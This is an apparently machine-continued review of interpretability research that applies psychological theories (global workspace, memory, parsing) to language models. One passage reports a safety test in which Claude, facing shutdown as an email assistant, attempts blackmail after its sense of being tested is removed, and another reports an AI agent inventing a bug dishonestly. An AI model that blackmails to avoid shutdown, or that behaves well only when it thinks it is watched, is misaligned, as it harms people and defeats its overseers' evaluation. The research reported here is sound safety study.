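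The researchers used population averaging to find chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in a large model, Llama 3 8B. The chunks detected these words in a new passage with few false alarms, and did better than the most relevant single features of an SAE. The comparison favours the chunks, because the researchers used labels to select many neurons at once, while the SAE learned its features without labels. A linear probe trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. The new passage was also very similar to the training passage, since both are about cheesecake and describe it as a match made in heaven.

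Wu and colleagues looked for a more abstract chunk, one that represents a story pattern in which a person goes somewhere for food, buys it, eats it and reacts. They averaged the activations at the ends of sentences in 20 such stories and used 13 stories with a different structure for comparison. In new stories, the resulting chunk was active at sentence ends only when the story followed the pattern. Researchers could test whether the chunk responds to particular topics or phrases instead of the pattern by reordering the sentences in the same stories.

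They then intervened on Llama. Inserting the chunk for "cheese" at one point in a prompt made the model more likely to write about cheese. Setting the neurons in a chunk to zero could stop the model from producing the corresponding word, even when the prompt would normally elicit it. These tests show that the chosen neurons affect the output, but they are weak evidence that the model uses chunks. Inserting an average activation for "cheese" is similar to inserting the word itself, and the same result could occur if the information lay along a direction.

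The test that sets neurons to zero has another weakness. Population averaging selects neurons whose activity is steady whenever "cheese" appears, but it would also select a neuron that is steady for every word. Some of the damage may therefore be unrelated to "cheese". Setting an equal number of other, equally steady neurons to zero, and checking what happens to unrelated words, would help separate general damage from damage specific to "cheese".

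The method without labels offers a check on how well chunks describe a large model. Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer of Llama as it read Jane Austen's *Emma*. The method assigns every activation to its nearest entry, so it turns any text into a sequence of chunks, even if the entries fit poorly. Some chunks closely matched parts of speech, such as possessive nouns. But in layer 10, the typical cosine similarity between an activation and its nearest entry was about 0.5, which means that the entry accounts for only about a quarter of the activation's squared length. Larger dictionaries did not consistently do better.

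### Averaging a passage or predicting the next one

In later tools, a "chunk" is any continuous stretch of text, whether or not its pattern recurs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains an SAE on the average activation over a span to find features that describe the whole span. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of averaging and prediction. They divided documents into passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained two main kinds of SAE on activations from Qwen3.5-9B. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average activation of the passage it receives. Cross-Chunk uses that average to predict the average of the neighbouring passage, which the model has processed separately.

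Averaging alone changed the kind of features that appeared. In a blind assessment of 1,000 random features from each SAE, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features represented a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE trained on single tokens. The design itself probably accounts for some of this increase, because averaging over at least 32 tokens partly cancels out the details of individual words.

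Prediction helped most in matching passages that came from the same document but shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right partner in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Bhalla and colleagues' type of SAE. Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level features over each passage too, so both tools could use the same amount of text. But Cross-Chunk had trained on almost the same task, predicting one passage from its neighbour, so its lead is stronger evidence about the effect of that training than about how Qwen works.

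The result on backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, depends least on the tool's design. Token-level SAEs often rely on cue words such as "wait", which also occur in sentences like "Please wait by the entrance". After Wang and colleagues removed the cue words, Mean-Chunk still found 66% of the backtracking cases, while both token-level SAEs found less than 5%. Mean-Chunk was trained only to reconstruct averages, so the information about backtracking must have come from Qwen's activations.

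## Did a theory of conscious access find a real mechanism in language models?

Temporal Feature Analysis and competing methods are based on ideas about how people follow a text over time. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a tool based instead on the fact that people can put some, but not most, of what happens in their brains into words. For example, a reader can say what a sentence was about, but not how her brain recognized the letters.

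### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain this difference. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as those for vision and movement, and most of their results stay local. A little information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other processes. These include speech production, so people can report whatever is in the workspace. They can also reason with it and use it in new tasks.

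Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed how networks of neurons might do this. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe two signs of a workspace in the brain. One is ignition. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, brain activity either surges and spreads to many regions or dies away. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness can produce either result. The other sign is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

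The theory is an account of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take no position on whether a language model has experiences. They ask only whether some of its representations do the job of a workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, lists five properties that set these representations apart:

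- Report: the model can name them when someone asks what it is thinking about.
- Control: the model can bring them up on request.
- Reasoning: they include the unspoken steps of a problem, and changing them changes the answer.
- Flexible use: many different tasks can draw on the same representation.
- Selectivity: routine processing does not depend on them.

Gurnee and colleagues searched for representations with the first property, then tested whether those representations also had the other four. The tests could have failed, because a model might have representations that only supply words for its output.

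### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose researchers want to know which words an activation h, at layer ℓ and token t, makes a model likely to produce. They can imagine changing h by a small amount δ and following the effect through the remaining layers. Attention carries information forward, so the change can affect the final activation at the same token and at every later one. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional:

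change in final activation at token t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in the final activation changes with each number in h. The model multiplies the final activation by another table, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the Jacobian by W_U therefore gives the rate at which each token's score changes with each number in h.

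On a single text, this effect mixes what a representation stands for with what the text happens to need it for. In a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening the representation of a spider makes "eight" more likely. Suppose it adds 0.8 to the score of "eight" there and 0.2 to the score of "spider". In each of three other texts, it adds nothing to "eight" and 0.6 to "spider". The average effect is then 0.2 on "eight" and 0.5 on "spider", which is the better label. (These numbers are invented.)

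Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, tokens t, and tokens t′ from t onwards

To read an activation, they use this one table in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the result, as the model does before producing its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This method, called the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make more likely, immediately or later in the text.

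Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens, which Kuribayashi and colleagues used to compare inner layers with reading times. The logit lens assumes that inner layers use the same format as the last one, so it works less well early in the network. The tuned lens corrects for changes in format, but it is trained to match the model's final output, so on a problem with several steps it tends to show the answer and skip the steps.

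Each token has a lens vector, the direction in the activations that most directly raises its score. There are more lens vectors than numbers in an activation, so with enough of them researchers could build almost any activation, and it would mean nothing to say that an activation was made of lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as everything they can build from a small number of lens vectors, usually at most 25, without subtracting any:

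J-space part of h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

They choose the vectors v and amounts c that together come closest to h. The remainder is the part outside the J-space. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

Researchers can also use the lens to intervene on activations. To swap "soccer" for "rugby", they measure how much of each lens vector the activation h contains and exchange the two amounts. If h contains 4 units of "soccer" and 1 unit of "rugby", the new activation contains 1 and 4, and the rest of the activation stays the same.

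### Report and reasoning

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before Claude gave that answer, and after the swap Claude answered "Rugby" instead. This mainly checks that the lens works, because the lens vector for "Rugby" is defined as a direction that makes "Rugby" more likely.

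Another experiment depends less on that definition. The researchers told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens vector for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, it reported lightning. It did not mention lightning earlier in its reply, so the vector did more than make Claude say the word at every opportunity.

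They also compared the J-space part of a concept with the rest. For each concept, they prompted Claude with "Tell me about [concept]", took its activation just before it replied, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then repeated the category experiment, swapping one part at a time.

A similar comparison used questions with an unspoken step, like the Dallas question that Lindsey and colleagues studied. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For the comparison, the researchers derived each unspoken concept from other prompts that implied it, without using the lens. The J-space part held about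 10% to 15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest answers | Two-step question: new answer the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The gap in the first column is partly due to scaling. The researchers made every change the same size, but a part with 6% to 7% of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the whole concept. The column therefore shows how strongly each part acts for its size, and it overstates how much the J-space part would contribute in ordinary use.

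The second column is better evidence because the model never outputs the concept that the researchers swap. Swapping the part of the concept outside the J-space still changed 28% of the answers, but holding the J-space fixed removed most of that effect. Later layers had apparently used the outside part to rebuild the J-space part.

The swap might have worked only because the lens vector for "ant" contains a little of "six", in which case it would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the unspoken concept with swapping the answers directly. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that Claude uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. On a separate set of 50 questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category, the concept swap succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and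 Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Longer calculations show the same order. When Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then 49. In interventions that did not use the lens, these values mattered at the same depths.

Planning gave a similar result. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude had "fight" in its J-space at the start of the next line and ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the J-space, Claude wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

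One of these experiments bears on what models store at full stops. The researchers gave Claude a record of past choices between A and B and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. At the final full stop, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping those lens vectors between the two prompts flipped Claude's choice in both directions. A decision about what to do next is closer to the wrap-up that readers do at the end of a sentence than is the word order that McCoy and colleagues recovered from full stops.

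### Control and flexible use

To test control, the researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" topped the lens's list across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the list switched to the rest of the word Claude was writing.

This is weak evidence of control, because mentioning a concept can bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling Claude to think about it. Arithmetic is a stricter test because the results don't have to appear in the prompt. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the J-space, followed by "seven" at later layers. Neither word was in the prompt, so Claude must have done the calculation.

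An instruction to ignore a concept made it appear less often than an instruction to think about it, but more often than no instruction. People also tend to think of a white bear when someone tells them not to. But mentioning a concept is enough to activate it in Claude, so the two effects need not have similar mechanisms.

To test flexible use, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several kinds of question. After they swapped "France" for "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. A single swap could not have changed all these answers if each kind of question relied on its own copy of the country. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 at double strength.

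It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were most common when the original concept's lens vector was only weakly active to begin with. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions the lens does not detect.

### What works without the J-space?

If the J-space is like a workspace, routine tasks should not need it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages, each with several tasks that depended on the language. At the question's tokens, they replaced the lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another, such as "Spanish" with "French".

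Claude now said French when asked to name the language. It answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked how to say "hello" in the passage's language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

The label "Spanish" was about equally common in the J-space during all these tasks, so its presence there did not show that Claude used it. The passage stayed in Spanish, which gave Claude plenty of other information for continuing it. The result shows that writing Spanish does not depend on the label, but not that a separate module does the writing.

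Some information enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. Claude can use a line's length to decide where to break the line without any count appearing in the J-space. When Claude had to predict the next word of a past-tense story, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear on the lens's list. It did appear when Claude was asked when the events took place.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept any vector whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. Claude's predictions on ordinary text mostly stayed the same, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the strongest version of the intervention.

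In tests on 14 tasks, Claude could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, judge sentiment and grammar, and find answers in a passage. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

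The tasks do not divide neatly into flexible and automatic ones. Exam questions are hardly automatic for people, while trivia mostly requires remembering a fact. Many of the tasks Claude could still do well supply the possible answers in the prompt, and many of those it did worse on require it to come up with its own words. Sparing the most likely next tokens protects the next word of a summary but not words planned for later, so some of the damage may come from disrupting the choice of words. This explanation works less well for two-step questions, where the answer is the next word.

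Gurnee and colleagues suggest we could define a task as automatic for a model if it does not need the J-space. But under that definition, the prediction that automatic tasks bypass the J-space could never fail. They acknowledge they cannot yet say in advance which tasks will need it. Until they can, the Spanish experiment is better evidence of selectivity than the list of 14 tasks, because its tasks all relied on the same information and differed only in how Claude used it.

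### Are the representations real?

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment and published their responses, including Dehaene and Naccache's, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of the commentators, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights:

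- Swapping lens vectors had a weak effect on what Qwen reported.
- Instructions to think about a concept had moderate success in bringing it into the J-space.
- Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked.
- On two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.
- The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed.

Nanda says that mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures. The result on two-step questions might have a simpler explanation, which is that the representations of France and Paris share a general "Frenchness". Swapping France for China would then push the answer from Paris towards Beijing, even if Qwen never identified the country as a separate step. In Claude, swapping the country took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation,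 but the results from Qwen provide no such evidence.

Nanda is still convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He was particularly impressed by the order of steps in Claude's arithmetic and by the choice between repeating and switching.

His team also found that Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" became active in Qwen after ambiguous sentences, especially at punctuation and line breaks. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made Qwen miss puns more often, although removing the tokens had little effect. If this preliminary result holds up, Qwen may use the end of a sentence to work out how to interpret it.

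An independent test on GPT-2 was less favorable to the Jacobian lens. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers of the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 layers of the 355-million-parameter version. Next-token recovery is a poor test of the Jacobian lens, which is meant to find concepts the model is not about to output. But the logit lens was also better at predicting the tokens up to five places further on, a task closer to the Jacobian lens's purpose.

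The GPT-2 test used a lens built from at most 150 texts, while Anthropic used a thousand. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because Anthropic found that ten texts worked almost as well in its own models. But the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2, and the test did not include problems with an unspoken step, which provide the best evidence in Claude. The test shows that the Jacobian lens is not always better than the logit lens, but it doesn't show that small models lack these representations.

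Evidence from safety tests is harder to interpret. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" as Claude read about the affair. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "scenario", Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

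Claude's suspicion that the situation was a test may therefore have contributed to its good behaviour. But the intervention also reduced how often Claude wrote that the scenario was a test, from 71% to 3%. Nanda points out that what a model writes affects what it does next, so some of the change in behaviour could come from what Claude wrote rather than from what it silently recognised.

### Did the theory help to find them?

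Other researchers had already found part of this mechanism without using the theory. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who used the logit lens to find the unspoken step in answering a question and changed the model's answer by intervening on that step. Gurnee and colleagues also say the logit lens captures much of the structure they found, though less reliably.

Nanda gives a reason to expect such representations without reference to the brain. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere in the residual stream. If many parts of the network produce or use the same concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient. Before he saw the results, he already suspected that models worked this way.

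The theory's main contribution was to suggest what else to test. An engineer looking for intermediate results might not have asked whether Claude could also report them, or whether it could write Spanish without the label "Spanish". Dehaene and Naccache suggested further experiments, based on tests of conscious access in people, and Anthropic's researchers ran versions of several of them:

| Test in people | Version for Claude | Result |
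|---|---|---|
| Show a stimulus at the threshold of awareness | Blend the input for two countries | The middle layers settle on one of them |
| Do two tasks at once | Hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic | Performance falls moderately |
| Avoid a response that comes automatically | Mention croissants and the Louvre, then ask for a country other than France | Without "France" in the early J-space, Claude fails to avoid it about five times as often |
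| Connect two events across a gap | Use sequences that end in "river" whenever they begin with "violin" | Removing the J-space does more harm when the gap is longer (preliminary) |

The experiment on avoiding the word "France" is the most informative. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made it much worse at avoiding the name. Removing it from the later part made Claude less likely to say "France" whether it was told to name the country or to avoid the name. The early representation therefore seems to help Claude hold back an obvious answer. Researchers could easily miss this if they looked only at how the model produces words.

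The blending experiment mixed 16 pairs of countries and put each blend at the end of a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the researchers changed the mixture. Starting a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This resembles ignition, but the whole activation switched, not just the J-space part. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues that also found sharp boundaries in middle layers, so abrupt switching may be a general property of these networks.

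Gurnee and colleagues also used the theory to devise a training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then training what it says when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on principles such as honesty when asked to pause. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on reports about work in which an AI agent had invented a software bug.

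On a scale from 0 to 1, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Removing 176 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's score unchanged. The prediction was specific and correct, though Nanda thinks several other theories could have suggested the same training. He says the workspace hypothesis seems to have made useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into such a match afterwards.

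### Is "workspace" the right name?

Dehaene and Naccache see many similarities between the J-space and a workspace in the brain, including the ability to report its contents and use them in many tasks. They also list several differences. They helped develop the theory, so they are experts but not neutral.

About 25 lens vectors are active at a time, while most estimates of human working memory capacity are 3 or 4 items. But several vectors can represent one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, the J-space soon contained nearly all 80 on the list, including many that Claude had not read yet. Claude was apparently representing the category rather than remembering each word.

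Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, point out in their commentary that the count could also be too low. The lens has one vector per token, so it can miss concepts that have no token of their own. Without a better way to count ideas, it is hard to tell how tight the limit is.

The brain's workspace also depends on recurrent loops, in which activity feeds back and sustains itself. Within a single pass through a language model, information only moves forward. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can substitute for a limited number of loops, and that a model can also use the words it has written as input. But a model has less need to keep information active, because attention can retrieve it from earlier tokens.

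Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the name can lead readers to confuse. The weakest is that a model has a set of representations that it can report and use flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream is a full workspace, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. On the third, Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they have not shown that Claude has separate modules.

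The evidence for a single stream comes partly from the model's internal structure. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplified lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads were also unusually good at copying J-space contents from one token to another. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads, the share of trials in which Claude reported planted thoughts fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

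Butlin and colleagues are not convinced, because the heads' scores are averages, and each head might copy only some of the J-space. They also point out that the lens selects directions that strongly influence the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model. These effects might still come from many independent mechanisms.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has a more basic objection. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he criticizes the method that all the experiments depend on and calls the J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* (2026), a newsletter essay, quotes his complaint that the researchers "drop most requirements" for a workspace, except those that naturally accompany reportability.

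He has a point about the definition, because none of the five properties requires modules, recurrent loops or sudden entry, which are some of the most distinctive parts of the theory. But the properties other than reportability do not all follow from it. The lens would have found words that Claude could report even if swapping "spider" for "ant" had left the number of legs unchanged, or if swapping "Spanish" for "French" had made Claude continue the passage in French. Those predictions about the mechanism could have failed, whatever they imply about consciousness.

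According to the same essay, Hoel also found that models with public weights do not divide clearly into early, workspace and output layers. Nanda's team saw somewhat similar divisions in Qwen, but the middle layers seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they chose the boundary between workspace and output layers partly after seeing the data. The evidence that models have usable intermediate concepts is therefore stronger than the evidence that these concepts occupy a distinct region of every model.

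Nanda's term, "working memory", fits the results with fewer assumptions. To justify "workspace", researchers would need to show how concepts enter the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues have not yet done. If concepts compete for entry through a shared mechanism, the J-space would be much more like the workspace in the theory. If each circuit adds its results independently, the J-space would be closer to a common format that many parts of the model use.

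## What have theories of memory, parsing, belief and emotion found?

Global workspace theory is an account of how the whole mind shares information. Most psychological theories cover a single ability, so they make narrower predictions about what a model should contain. Researchers have used theories of memory, parsing, belief and emotion to guide searches inside language models, but some of these theories contributed much more to the findings than others.

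### Memory: why one word brings back its neighbours

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then name as many as they can, in any order. After naming one word, they tend to continue with a word that was close to it in the list. They also favour words that came after it over words that came before.

The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential theory of human memory, explains both habits by a mental context that changes with each word:

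new context = ρ × old context + β × context brought in by the current word

β sets how far each word shifts the context, and ρ keeps the context's overall size constant. Memory links every word to the context at the moment it arrived. Suppose the list is "light, cat, table, water" and β is 0.6, which makes ρ 0.8. When "water" arrives, the context contains "table" at a strength of 0.6, "cat" at 0.48 and "light" at 0.38. Recalling "table" later brings back the context in which it appeared. That context resembles those of its neighbours, so they come to mind too. The words after "table" have an advantage because their contexts include "table" itself.

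Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared CMR with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "cat table" and "cat" appears again later, an induction head looks back at the word after the first "cat" and makes "table" more likely. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer, which can take two forms:

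- The earlier head labels each position with the word before it. The induction head then looks for the position labelled "cat".
- The earlier head finds where "cat" appeared before and passes that position on. The induction head then looks one place further along.

CMR works much like the version that passes on a position. A word retrieves its old context, which then retrieves the next word. Ji-An and colleagues showed that CMR's equations can be written as a two-layer attention network of this kind, with the context in place of the position.

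When β is 1, the context holds only the latest word, and CMR recalls the list strictly in order, as an ideal induction head would. The theory therefore adds to the induction-head account only if the heads also favour words further away than the next one, as people do.

Ji-An and colleagues gave 12 models a list of random words twice and measured how each head's attention scores varied with distance. For the strongest induction heads, CMR's curve had an average squared error of 0.05 to 0.12, compared with about 1 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. The best-fitting values of β were also similar to those for people. CMR describes these attention scores well, but a different mechanism could produce the same curve.

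Interpretability researchers had already described these heads in 2021, without using the theory, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had linked them to in-context learning. Ji-An and colleagues tested that link further by removing heads. In most of their models, removing the 10% that CMR fitted best reduced in-context learning more than removing random heads did. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

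Later work showed that this measure is a poor guide to learning from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. They tested 12 models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Because some heads score highly on both measures, the researchers left the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed performance about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads seriously harmed performance, even with the top induction heads left in place. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction may still help a model learn the more abstract function-vector method.

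In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to free recall on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 random words, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and checked which word the model predicted next. Several models clearly favoured the word that had followed it in the list. None showed the gradual decline on both sides of the repeated word that is typical of people, and Llama barely favoured any position.

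Both results can be true, because Ji-An and colleagues fitted the raw attention scores, before the model turns them into weights. A difference of 3 between two raw scores becomes a ratio of about 20 to 1 in the weights, so a gentle slope in the scores can become a sharp peak in the weights. Even so, the human-like part of the pattern seems to have little influence on what these models write.

Induction heads matter for repeating a list in order. When Bajaj and colleagues asked an instruction-trained Llama to copy lists of 14 letters, it followed a letter with the next one in the list 98% of the time. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 28%, while removing 50 random heads reduced it to 90%. The results were noisy, though. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads.

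### Remembering the order of a novel

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) starts from competing psychological theories of how people remember which of two events happened earlier. People may retrieve a signal of when each event occurred, which is the idea behind CMR, or they may work out the order from the plot.

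Ninety-seven people who had finished *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the previous 30 days read pairs of 50-word passages from it and judged which came first. Two Llama 3.1 models were given the whole novel and then asked the same kind of question. Both people and models were close to chance when the passages were near each other and improved as the distance grew. The models reached at least 70% accuracy on the most distant pairs.

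The researchers then shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot but left every passage with a definite position. The models' accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests that they had not relied on the plot. The researchers also found a single attention head in the models that retrieves a signal of where a passage first appeared, and the models' performance depended on it. They had identified that signal using a list of random nouns, so it could not have come from a story.

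This supports the time-signal theory for Llama but is weaker evidence for it in people, who never read the shuffled version. The similar accuracy curves may also have different causes. The models had the exact words of both passages in their context, while the readers had to remember a book they had finished up to a month earlier.

### Parsing: does a model hold two readings at once?

Garden-path sentences raise the old questions of whether people follow a single reading until it fails or keep several open, and whether, after a failure, they repair the structure they have built or analyse the sentence again. Lubana and colleagues' similarity test on such sentences could not show which reading a model settles on, but an earlier study had intervened on the readings directly.

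Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2B using sentence openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma can come next if the politician signed the bill, or "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. In Pythia, they found 65 SAE features that pushed the prediction one way or the other. Most early-layer features detected a single word, such as "the", which should not favour either reading. Later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses.

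They then switched on the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features and moved the end of the clause back to "signed". This reversed Pythia's preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. Without any intervention, more than half of the features for each reading were active at once, which suggests that Pythia represents both readings, though it favours one.

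To test for repair, the researchers asked questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Only Gemma answered reliably enough to study. If it repaired its first reading, it should use the same grammatical features to answer, but the overlap was 0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other. It did not appear to build new grammatical features either. The features that most influenced its answers were unrelated to either reading, and many simply promoted "Yes" or "No".

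Neither human theory predicted this result, but the test may have missed something. The circuits were incomplete, and a circuit would need more than 1,000 features to reproduce Gemma's behaviour. Answering a question afterwards is also a different task from processing the word that reveals the mistake.

### What happens to the abandoned reading?

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied how a garden-path sentence affects the next sentence in 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer first seems to be what the man hunted. People who have just read such a sentence are slightly more likely to complete "While the nurse washed" with an object, such as "the baby".

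Two theories of this kind of influence, called priming, disagree about what the abandoned reading should do:

- Residual activation: a structure stays active after use, so people should reuse the abandoned reading, especially if they had strongly expected it.
- Error-driven learning: people learn from failed predictions, so they should move away from the reading that failed.

Ding measured how strongly each model preferred "washed the baby," to "washed, the baby" after different sentences. A missing comma or an unusual verb could affect this preference by itself, so the measure subtracts both effects:

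residue = (preference after "hunted the deer" − preference after "slept the deer") − (preference after "hunted, the deer" − preference after "slept, the deer")

Each phrase stands for a full sentence ending in "ran into the woods". The abandoned reading left a residue that averaged 0.72 on a natural-log scale, which means it roughly doubled the odds of an object. That was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer was the object.

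The theory of error-driven learning was also partly right. In 21 of 22 models, the more surprising the word "ran" had been, the less surprising the next garden-path sentence was. Residual activation mainly affected what a model would generate, while error-driven learning mainly affected how it processed its input.

Ding then located the two effects. A transformer computes its activations for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and cannot change them afterwards. When it processes later words, it can use those activations or the ones at "ran into the woods", which reflect the corrected reading. Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, and on average only 37% of the residue remained. In the two largest models tested, almost none remained. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" left all of the residue. The models therefore analyse the sentence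 correctly, but they also keep the wrong analysis in the activations at "the deer", where it can affect how they process later words.

Ding defined the residue only after looking at two models, which weakens the result somewhat, but the residue was positive in all 22 models tested on a new set of sentences. Ding also found that copying the human experiment directly would have given the wrong answer. After a garden-path sentence, Llama-3.1-70B wrote objects 17.6 percentage points less often than after the version with a comma. The models had copied the omission of the comma and written garden-path sentences of their own, which people speaking aloud cannot do.

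Models also retain abandoned information when the revision has nothing to do with grammar. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models were still biased towards Thursday. Keeping earlier material available may therefore be a general property of transformers that a theory of parsing happened to reveal.

None of this fully explains why people find garden-path sentences so much harder than models do. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* tested whether people struggle because they keep fewer readings of a sentence open than models. Forcing a model to consider only the misleading reading produced larger predicted delays than forcing it to consider both, but still smaller delays than people's. Allowing only one reading at a time, without specifying which, produced the smallest predicted delays of all, the opposite of what the researchers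 expected.

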